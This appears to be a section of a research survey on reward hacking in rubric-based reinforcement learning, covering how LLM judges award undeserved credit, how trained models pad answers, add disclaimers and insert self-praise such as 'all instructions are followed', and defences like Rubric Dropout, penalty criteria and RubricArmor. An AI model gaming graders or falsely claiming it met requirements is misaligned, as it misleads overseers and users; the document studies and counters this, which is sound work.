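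To find out how much the judges relied on the required content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training. They had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each, one with only the generic statements removed and one with only the content needed to meet the criterion removed, all of it. The table shows how often the edited answers still earned credit for the criterion.

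| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A careful judge would almost never have given credit once the required content was removed. The newer judge did better, but it still gave credit more than two thirds of the time. These percentages may overstate how often the judges wrongly give credit in general. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content. Some of the original answers may also have lacked that content already, because training favours answers that earn undeserved credit.

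In GRPO, one such credit can reverse what the model learns from an answer. Suppose four answers deserve rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The last one has an advantage of −1.41, so training makes answers like it less likely. If the judge wrongly gives it another 0.3 for an action it doesn't include, its reward rises to 0.7 and its advantage to +1.51. Training now encourages the worst answer most, and it discourages the two middle answers, whose advantage was previously zero.

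MetaRubric's remedy is to ask the judge for three scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion. *Satisfaction* is whether the answer meets the requirement, *coverage* is whether the required information or action is present, and *support* is whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up. The criterion earns the lowest of the three:

$$\rho = \min(u_{\text{satisfaction}},\ u_{\text{coverage}},\ u_{\text{support}}).$$

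In the stent case, the judge might still give full marks for satisfaction but should give zero for coverage because the question is missing, so the criterion would earn nothing. Coverage alone isn't enough either, because a reply that gives the wrong sample size for a study covers the sample size without satisfying a criterion that asks for the correct one.

The method also caps the whole answer's reward at a score for how well the evidence supports all its claims, including those no criterion covers. It then multiplies the reward by $(1+Q)/2$, where $Q$ is the lowest of the answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision. A badly padded answer with a $Q$ of 0.2 would keep 60% of its reward.

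When Fan and Yoon removed the coverage and support scores and the limit for unsupported claims, the trained models scored 1.22 points lower on HealthBench's hard questions and 2.59 points lower on the questions about dental X-rays. Like the method's other results, these come from single training runs. The same judge gives all three scores in one call, so a judge that scores an answer as if missing content were there may make the same mistake when scoring coverage. Repeating the deletion test with the three scores would test this.

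### A signal for when to stop

Having a panel of three leading models check the answers throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a cheaper signal, the *self-internalisation gap*, which needs only the model being trained. The model first writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in its prompt. It then calculates how likely it would have been to write the same answers with and without the rubric. For each answer, the gap is

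$$\Delta = \frac{\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question and rubric})}{\text{number of tokens in the answer}},$$

and the researchers average it over all the answers. (A token is a word or part of a word.) If the average log-probability per token is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. A typical token is then about 74% as likely without the rubric, since $e^{-0.3}$ is 0.74. As the gap closes towards zero, the model answers more as it would with the rubric in front of it.

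This works because the model already writes good answers when the rubric is in the prompt, at least by the rubric's standards. Before any training, the panel gave the model 0.75 on medical questions when it could see the criteria. Without them, the model trained with the weaker judge never scored above about 0.38. The answers written with the rubric stayed good throughout training, so they provide a steady target.

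In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 training steps of that score's peak. The weaker judge's own score was still at or near its highest at the end of training, so it could not be used to tell when to stop. In the medical runs with the weaker judge, across all three model sizes, stopping when the gap peaked would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when that judge's own score peaked.

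But the gap can only show whether the model is getting closer to meeting the rubric's criteria. With the stronger judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though the final medical model's answers had serious faults that the rubric barely covered.

### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still favour the worse answer. On 500 medical prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the model trained with the stronger judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel of three models preferred the original on 78.4%. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the panel preferred the trained model when it used the rubric and the original when it didn't.

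These are the panel's average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7:

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved completeness and made everything else worse, especially conciseness. Overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, fell more with the weaker judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

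The comparison "without the rubric" was not entirely neutral, because the panel's instructions still described five dimensions with score anchors. The panel also had instructions to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer, which favoured the original model.

The anchors for factual correctness were based on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two minor errors and a 1 for five or more false claims. The trained model's answers were 2.8 times as long, so they would have contained more errors even if each claim was just as likely to be true. Length may explain most of the extra errors. As the model met more of the criteria that reward content, its answers contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of false claims hardly changed (−0.01). The model may not have become less accurate per claim, but a patient still has more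 false statements to act on.

The answers were probably longer partly because the rubrics mostly rewarded including content. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for these prompts into *presence* criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, and *absence* criteria, which reward it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Presence criteria made up 90.2% of the weight.

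| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met by original model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All presence criteria | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| All absence criteria | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

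Disclaimers improved far more than statements of fact, presumably because a model can add "see a doctor if you are worried" to almost any answer without knowing more medicine. The weights are probably imbalanced because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead or ramble.

This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. When the model met more presence criteria for a given prompt, its answer also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while absence criteria had no such relation with length. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights as a test. On HealthBench, where absence criteria have 22.5% of the weight, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The better balance of HealthBench's rubrics can't have caused this smaller decline, because training didn't use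 them. The prompts are a more likely explanation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides more direct evidence of what such rubrics reward by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by only about one point. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward considerably, but naming only the general topic did not raise it. Recommending a risky test that the patient didn't need did not lower the reward, because no criterion forbade it. A model can therefore increase its reward by adding names and details, whether or not they help the patient.

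### What weakness weighting adds

In a weighted sum, the points for meeting a criterion don't depend on how hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care and a reminder to stay hydrated. With equal weights, both earn the same reward, though only the decision takes clinical reasoning. Training a model to maximise reward therefore favours learning to add the reminder first.

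Weighting a rubric toward a model's known weaknesses increases the reward for real improvement in those areas, but it also increases the reward for an easy imitation that fools the judge. The most heavily weighted dimension therefore gives the largest score gain to any person or training algorithm that finds a good imitation.

In the earlier web page example, weakness weights meant that a page could lose two points of craft to gain one point of design quality and still score higher overall. The score rises just as much if the design gain isn't real, for instance if the judge mistakes an odd layout for good design.

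*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out this kind of trade in general form. If a model exploits dimension $h$, with weight $\lambda_h$, the trick pays when

$$\lambda_h\,\Delta_h > \sum_{i\neq h} \lambda_i\,L_i,$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the gain on the exploited dimension and $L_i$ is the loss on each of the others. Raising $\lambda_h$ increases the left side. If the weights must add up to 1, it also shrinks the right side.

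Extra weight on a dimension raises the reward for real improvement and imitation at the same rate, so it makes that dimension more attractive relative to the others without changing the balance between the two. How much of the resulting gain is real depends mostly on the judge, which may be least reliable on that dimension if it shares the generator's weaknesses. Anthropic's web pages may be a mild example, since the phrase "museum quality" made them converge on one look even though originality was one of the rubric's criteria. Imitation also takes little effort, so it can displace work on other dimensions even more easily than real improvement does.

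This argument is an inference. In the closest experiment, reported in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus for a known shortcut, a feature unrelated to quality, and varied the size of the bonus. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a rigid format. The researchers recorded the ordinary score separately, so they could see when the model began to optimise for the bonus.

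They tested each feature on general instructions and on HealthBench, and the model exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases. The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
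| Self-praise | General instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Rigid format | General instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | General instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

The model generally found a shortcut sooner when that shortcut already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training was encouraging those answers anyway. This is an example of causal Goodhart, and it suggests that a model may first learn to fake the features people associate with good work. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, well below the 42.8 it scored before any training and the 47.4 scored by a model trained without the bonus.

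Wang and colleagues then tried bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. With a larger bonus, the model found the shortcut sooner, but the shortcut then spread at almost the same speed. The rigid format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers at every bonus size. When asked for that format, the untrained model could produce it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The researchers conclude that the difficulty of producing a shortcut limits its spread. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards may also make bonus size matter less, because once the bonus causes most of the variation in rewards, making it larger hardly changes the advantages.

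If weights work like these bonuses, a heavier weight would make a model discover an imitation earlier, but once discovered, an easy imitation would spread quickly whatever the weight. Weights may not work this way, because the bonuses rewarded a useless feature, while a weighted dimension also allows real improvement. The experiment also used only one small model.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about training with a main and an auxiliary reward. Changing the weights changed when the auxiliary reward took over, but not where training ended up. A simple version of its analysis shows why. Suppose a model must choose between the real task, which earns 1 point if it succeeds, and a side task that reliably earns $w$. The real task earns more on average only if its chance of success is greater than $w$. At a 70% chance, any $w$ below 0.7 is safe. On prompts where the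 model almost never succeeds, the side task scores higher on average even with a tiny $w$. The boundary is somewhat different in the paper's calculations for GRPO with groups of eight answers, but there too, no single weight is safe for a set of prompts that includes very hard ones.

A known weakness is something the model rarely gets right, so imitation has its greatest advantage there. Reducing the weight would delay the problem without solving it. MetaRubric's 20% limit on weight increases may provide the same modest help.

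*Focal Reward* (2026) provides some evidence that weakness weighting works as intended. It shifts weight during training towards the criteria that answers meet least well, and the criteria with the most room for improvement improved the most. However, criterion scores would also rise if the model had learned to imitate quality convincingly. To distinguish real improvement from imitation, researchers could train the same model several times with the same rubric and judge, changing only the weight of one weak dimension, and have an independent panel measure the exploitation rate on that dimension.

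## Making a rubric harder to game

A shortcut that satisfies a fixed rubric earns the same reward every time the model uses it. Many criteria, such as "uses clear language", are generic, so one shortcut can work on thousands of prompts. Most remedies change the rubric or how it produces a reward, but some of the most useful ones only change how people check the results.

### Dropping criteria at random

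Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues published in August 2026, leaves a new random selection of criteria out of the reward at each training step. It applies the same remaining criteria to every answer to a prompt, because GRPO compares those answers with one another. Tests always use the full rubric. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

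Here are two invented replies about a toddler's fever. Reply A is mostly a template, and reply B has more substance.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses clear headings | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Is well organised | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Advises seeing a doctor if worried | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Names the warning signs that call for a doctor | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Takes the child's age into account | 2 | Not met | Met |

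With the full rubric, A wins by 6/11 to 5/11. There are ten ways to drop two of the five criteria, and B wins in three of them. For example, B wins by 5/7 to 2/7 if the criteria for headings and for advice to see a doctor are dropped. In a group with only these two replies, A's advantage is +1 at every step without dropout. With dropout, it is +1 in seven of the ten cases and −1 in three, an average of +0.4, so training still favours the template but less consistently.

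In general, suppose each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$. If criterion $k$ contributes $c_k$ weighted points to an answer's lead over its group's average, the lead that counts has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k c_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k c_k^2.$$

Dropout scales every answer's expected score by the same factor, $1-f$, which GRPO's standardisation removes, so dropout affects training only through the noise it adds. At $f = 0.5$, a 4-point lead has a standard deviation of 2 if it comes from a single criterion, and 1 if it comes from four criteria worth a point each. Shortcuts that exploit one heavy criterion therefore get the least reliable reward. The reward for real improvement on that criterion is equally noisy, which is a drawback of weighting toward known weaknesses. Yang and colleagues offer this calculation as intuition and haven't shown that it explains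 their results.

They tested the method by having two judges grade the model's answers every 20 steps. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the training reward, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, served only as a reference. None of the test questions appeared in training. The medical test used HealthBench's hard questions, and the medical training prompts came from a different dataset. The science training prompts were built from ResearchQA, so the science test used 368 other ResearchQA questions. If the reference judge were always too harsh by the same amount, that alone couldn't make its scores fall while the training judge's scores rose, but errors that change with the answers could.

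Without dropout, the 8B Qwen model's scores on the medical questions rose at first with both judges. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On the science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

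The table gives Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600, in per cent:

| Model size and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. Much of the 8B model's gain in medicine came from criteria about the patient's context. It met 44.0% of these with 50% dropout, up from 31.3%. Its results on communication hardly changed. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining ones no longer covered everything that mattered.

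The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every figure comes from one training run. Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical model with 50% dropout twice. It scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, so the largest medical gain in the table disappeared when they repeated the training. The science gains are more convincing because they are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

Dropout also slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With 50% dropout, the 8B model still lost 16.4 points in science after its peak. An explicit length penalty would be a simpler defence against answers that run to the length limit, but the published comparisons don't include one. They cover only dropout rates and POW3R, which did worse than fixed weights.

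When one criterion is dropped, a near-duplicate can keep rewarding the same shortcut. In the example, "uses clear headings" and "is well organised" overlap, and dropping two of the five criteria at random removes both only one time in ten. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group as a unit. At a rate of 50%, it beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and model size. The 2.8-point gain came from the 4B medical model, where the comparison used the later of two runs for each method. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

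### Penalties for known tricks

A rubric can include criteria that penalize known tricks. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The model began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge rewarded them. The researchers so added two criteria for every prompt. One requires a clean answer without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires that the last sentence not be cut off.

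The reward was 1 for an answer that met every criterion and 0 for any other, so one boastful sentence could reduce an answer's reward to 0. In an equally weighted sum of 30 criteria, the same sentence would lose only about 3% of the maximum reward, which may be less than the boast gains. A penalty for cheating therefore works better as a condition for earning any reward than as one more item in the sum.

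He and colleagues report that the two criteria solved the problem and that the boasts and overlong answers returned without them, but they give only examples, not counts. They had also trained the judge on human verdicts for about 19,000 prompts, which raised its F1 score for agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728, so the better judge may account for much of the improvement.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes self-praise in another training run, where a model increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when it had left out the required explanation. To measure this, the researchers searched for such claims and had a judge regrade the answers, ignoring the claims and quoting supporting text for each criterion. After 600 steps, all eight answers had full rubric credit on 41.2% of prompts, so rubric scores could no longer separate honest answers from boastful ones on those prompts.

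The developers of Rubicon-Preview, an open model trained on a large bank of rubrics, also wrote "defence" rubrics after studying how their model cheated, for example through flattery. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares Rubicon-Preview with its base model. Rubicon-Preview did better on several open-ended benchmarks but worse on IFEval and IFBench, which test instruction following. The comparison doesn't isolate the defence rubrics, so it can't show whether they helped.

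Penalties only cover tricks that the rubric's writer foresaw. Using ordinary programs wherever they can do the checking leaves fewer openings for new ones, since flattery has no effect on a word count. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) puts such checks ahead of model judges and shows each judge only the context needed for its criterion.

### Changing the rubric as the model changes

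Some methods can also revise the rubric during training as new tricks appear. *CARE* (2026) rewrites criteria that have loopholes and adds criteria for what the rubric doesn't cover. Online elicitation (Rezaei et al., 2025) compares answers and turns the differences into new criteria.

The video script experiment by Tian and colleagues is the best-controlled test of a single revision. For each of three types of video, they took the model just before the first change to its shared rubric and trained two copies for 20 more steps, one with the old rubric and one with the revised rubric. Both copies saw the same data in the same order. GPT-5.4 then scored scripts from both on twelve fixed measures. Scripts from the copies trained with the revised rubric scored higher by an average of 0.12 points out of 100 after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20. The effect is small and comes from three pairs of runs,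 but little other than the rubric could have caused it.

The gains over full training were larger. Each score averages four runs:

| How the rubric changed | Fixed rubric | Changing rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Five revisions of a rubric shared by all prompts | 72.8 | 73.9 |
| Replacing saturated criteria, prompt by prompt | 72.0 | 75.8 |

GPT-5.4 also wrote the replacement criteria, so it may have been biased toward scripts that matched its own preferences. A blind human comparison of 60 pairs reduces that concern: most raters preferred the script from the prompt-by-prompt method in 38 cases and the script from the fixed rubric in 13. The prompt-by-prompt method needed only 7.8% more model calls, and the shared revisions needed 0.3% more. Replacement criteria that described a flaw to avoid did better than those that described a quality to include (75.8 against 74.0). This fits the evidence that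 rubrics often include too little about what an answer should leave out.

But changing the rubric isn't enough by itself. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods to the same task, and both scored lower than the corresponding fixed rubrics, by 1.2 and 1.6 points. In EvoRubric, Guan and colleagues found that new criteria from a separate, untrained model added only 0.3 points over fixed rubrics with an 8B model and 0.02 with a 14B one. A model that learned to write its own criteria gained 3.4 and 2.1 points.

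That success depended on checking that the criteria were valid. When Guan and colleagues removed the check, annotators judged 39% of the final criteria invalid, compared with 5% with it. On LLMEval-Med, a set of Chinese medical questions, the model trained without the check scored 47.8, down from 49.3 before training.

Neither team tracked how much undeserved credit the models received. Their results show that good revisions lead to better answers, but answers could improve even if the models cheated as much as before. Progress reports still need a fixed rubric.

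### Repairing the rubric before training

Some rubric weaknesses are easier to fix before a model learns to exploit them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors at the top of the scale, where the reward fails to distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones.

A judge's errors matter most among the best answers. Suppose two judges rank ten answers. The first orders the best five correctly and the worst five at random, and the second does the reverse. They make equally many mistakes on average, but the first always picks the best answer, while the second picks it only one time in five. Training also moves the model towards better answers, so the second judge's rankings become less useful as the model improves.

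An ordinary model rarely produces answers good enough to serve as examples. Stronger models can supply them, but *Chasing the Tail* warns that naive training on those answers gives the wrong reward for the weaker model. Its method instead refines the rubric's criteria until they can tell varied, high-quality answers apart.

RubricArmor looks for bad answers that a rubric would accept. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, a different team from the one behind Rubric Dropout, use a model to attack each rubric before training:

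1. An attacker writes an answer that should pass every criterion while failing the task.
2. The judge confirms that the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which sees neither the criteria nor the scores, confirms that the answer has a serious defect.
4. A repairer changes the rubric, and the judge checks that the bad answer now loses marks.
5. A reviewer checks that the new criteria catch the defect and that the other valid criteria remain.

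The repair process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no accepted change. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name, so the repair added a check of the location.

RubricArmor compares several kinds of rubric in two ways. First, GPT-4.1 mini used them to choose the better answer in pairs from nine test sets. Second, three small models trained on 2,000 chatbot prompts with the rubrics as rewards, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers with reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns adjust for length.

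| Rubric | Better answer chosen | Wins, Qwen2.5 3B | Wins, Qwen2.5 7B | Wins, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 15.6 | 28.9 | 40.0 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 70.1 | 18.2 | 30.2 | 41.7 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0 | 22.8 | 31.9 | 41.9 |
| RubricArmor | 77.1 | 24.3 | 33.6 | 42.4 |

Both methods improved on rubrics written from the prompt alone, but the differences were small for Qwen3 4B, the strongest of the three models before training. Writing out the bad answer seems to matter, since the share of correct choices fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average for JudgeBench, so the gain came from better criteria rather than a longer list.

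Some of the gain may come from putting correct answers into the rubric. Many test questions have a correct answer, and the repairer must state the facts needed to judge each criterion, so each repair gives the system another chance to work out that answer. When a stronger model, GLM-5.1, wrote the rubrics, RubricArmor raised accuracy on JudgeBench only from 85.4% to 86.3%.

One model also serves as the attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect it can't recognise will survive every round. The training experiments did not track a reference judge's scores over time, and GPT-4.1 is closely related to the judge used in training. The experiments show that the repaired rubrics produced better models by that measure, but they are only indirect evidence that the models cheated less.

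### Checks outside training

Someone who uses a rubric to revise work can look for signs that the score has stopped tracking quality. The simplest precaution is to keep every version and choose the best at the end, because scores can fall in later rounds even without cheating. In a training run by Rao and Callison-Burch, the average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the last two.

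The judge used in training shouldn't be the only one used to choose which version of the model to keep. In the Rubric Dropout experiment's medical run without dropout, GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising and gave no reason to stop, while Claude's peaked near step 240. Keeping the version Claude scored highest would have given a score of 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science. The late averages with 50% dropout were 30.1% and 57.4%, so choosing the right version would have helped more than dropout. The peak scores are slightly inflated because each is the highest of about 30 measurements. It's better to choose the version on one set of prompts and report its score on another.

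An independent judge can still miss what the rubric leaves out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes rubric exploitation as overfitting to a single estimate of quality. An overall judgement made without the rubric gives a second estimate. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, such judgements showed that longer, more complete answers had become worse overall. Every few rounds, a judge could compare the latest output with an earlier one, without seeing the rubric or knowing which is newer.

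People should read some of the top scorers as well, since these are the outputs most likely to have fooled the judge. Suppose 8% of outputs deserve full marks and another 2% get them through a trick. Those fakes then make up 20% of the top scorers. Someone who reads 20 outputs at random has a 33% chance of seeing at least one fake, compared with 99% for 20 random top scorers. None of the experiments above tested this kind of review, and it works only if the reader can recognise the trick.

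### Whether to show the generator the rubric

A generator that sees the rubric can tailor its answers to the wording, but hiding the rubric may cause it to miss what the user wants. Hiding it also gives little protection during training. Mahmoud and colleagues' models didn't see the rubric when writing their answers, but still learned to exploit it because they were rewarded for answers the judge accepted.

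There is little direct evidence from outside training on whether hiding the criteria helps. In *GRACE-DS*, the earlier experiment with data science agents, the quality of the results fell slightly less when the agents could see the criteria, but the difference is too small to settle the question. In Anthropic's work, the first web page improved when Claude could see the criteria, but the phrase "museum quality" then made the designs look more alike.

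Whether to show the generator a criterion should depend more on the criterion's content than on a general rule. There is good reason to show "Gives the date on which each change takes effect", because it describes what residents need, but "Says that the parking fee rises to £55" reveals the answer and should stay hidden. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Ranasinghe, Pakin and O'Malley keep this kind of information from the generator by giving only the judge the source material for each question. They don't compare this with giving it to both.

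It is sensible to show the generator the dimensions and anchors but withhold a few criteria of the same kind. If scores rise on the visible criteria but not on the hidden ones, the generator is probably learning the rubric's wording. If the judge's critiques mention the hidden criteria, the generator will soon learn those too.

### Countermeasures compared

| Countermeasure | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
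|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger training judge | Credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet | In medicine, 15–21% of new credit was undeserved, against up to 65% with a weaker judge; gaps in the rubric remained | More expensive judging throughout training |
| Lowest of three scores per criterion | Credit for missing or unsupported content | Small gains in single runs, as part of a larger set of checks | More work for the judge |
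| Rubric Dropout | Shortcuts that pay at every step | Gains of 2 to 7 points in science; less certain in medicine; scores still declined | No extra judge calls |
| Block Dropout | Shortcuts that near-duplicate criteria keep rewarding | Ahead in six comparisons, but one reversed in an earlier pair of runs | Grouping the criteria once |
| Penalty criteria | Tricks that somebody has already seen | Examples without counts | Somebody must spot each trick |
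| Revising the rubric during training | Saturated, flawed or missing criteria | Gains of 1.1 and 3.8 points for Tian and colleagues; two other methods did worse than fixed rubrics | 0.3% to 7.8% more model calls, plus validity checks |
| *Chasing the Tail* | Errors among the best answers | Better than rubrics written from the prompt alone in the RubricArmor tests | A supply of varied, excellent answers |
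| RubricArmor | Loopholes and gaps present from the start | Better choices and better trained models; undeserved credit not measured | Up to seven rounds of model calls per prompt |
| Self-internalisation gap as a stopping signal | Training for too long | Peaked within 100 steps of the reference panel's score in four runs | Extra calculations with the model in training |
| Keeping the best version | Decline in later rounds | Would have beaten dropout's late scores for the 8B model in both subjects | Regular scoring by an independent judge |
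| Overall judgement without the rubric | Qualities the rubric leaves out | Reversed the rubric's preference on 304 of 432 medical prompts | Extra comparisons |
| Human review of top scorers | Tricks that fool every model judge | Untested | Readers' time |
| Hiding the rubric from the generator | Writing to the rubric's wording | No protection in training; small, inconclusive differences for agents | Less guidance for the generator |
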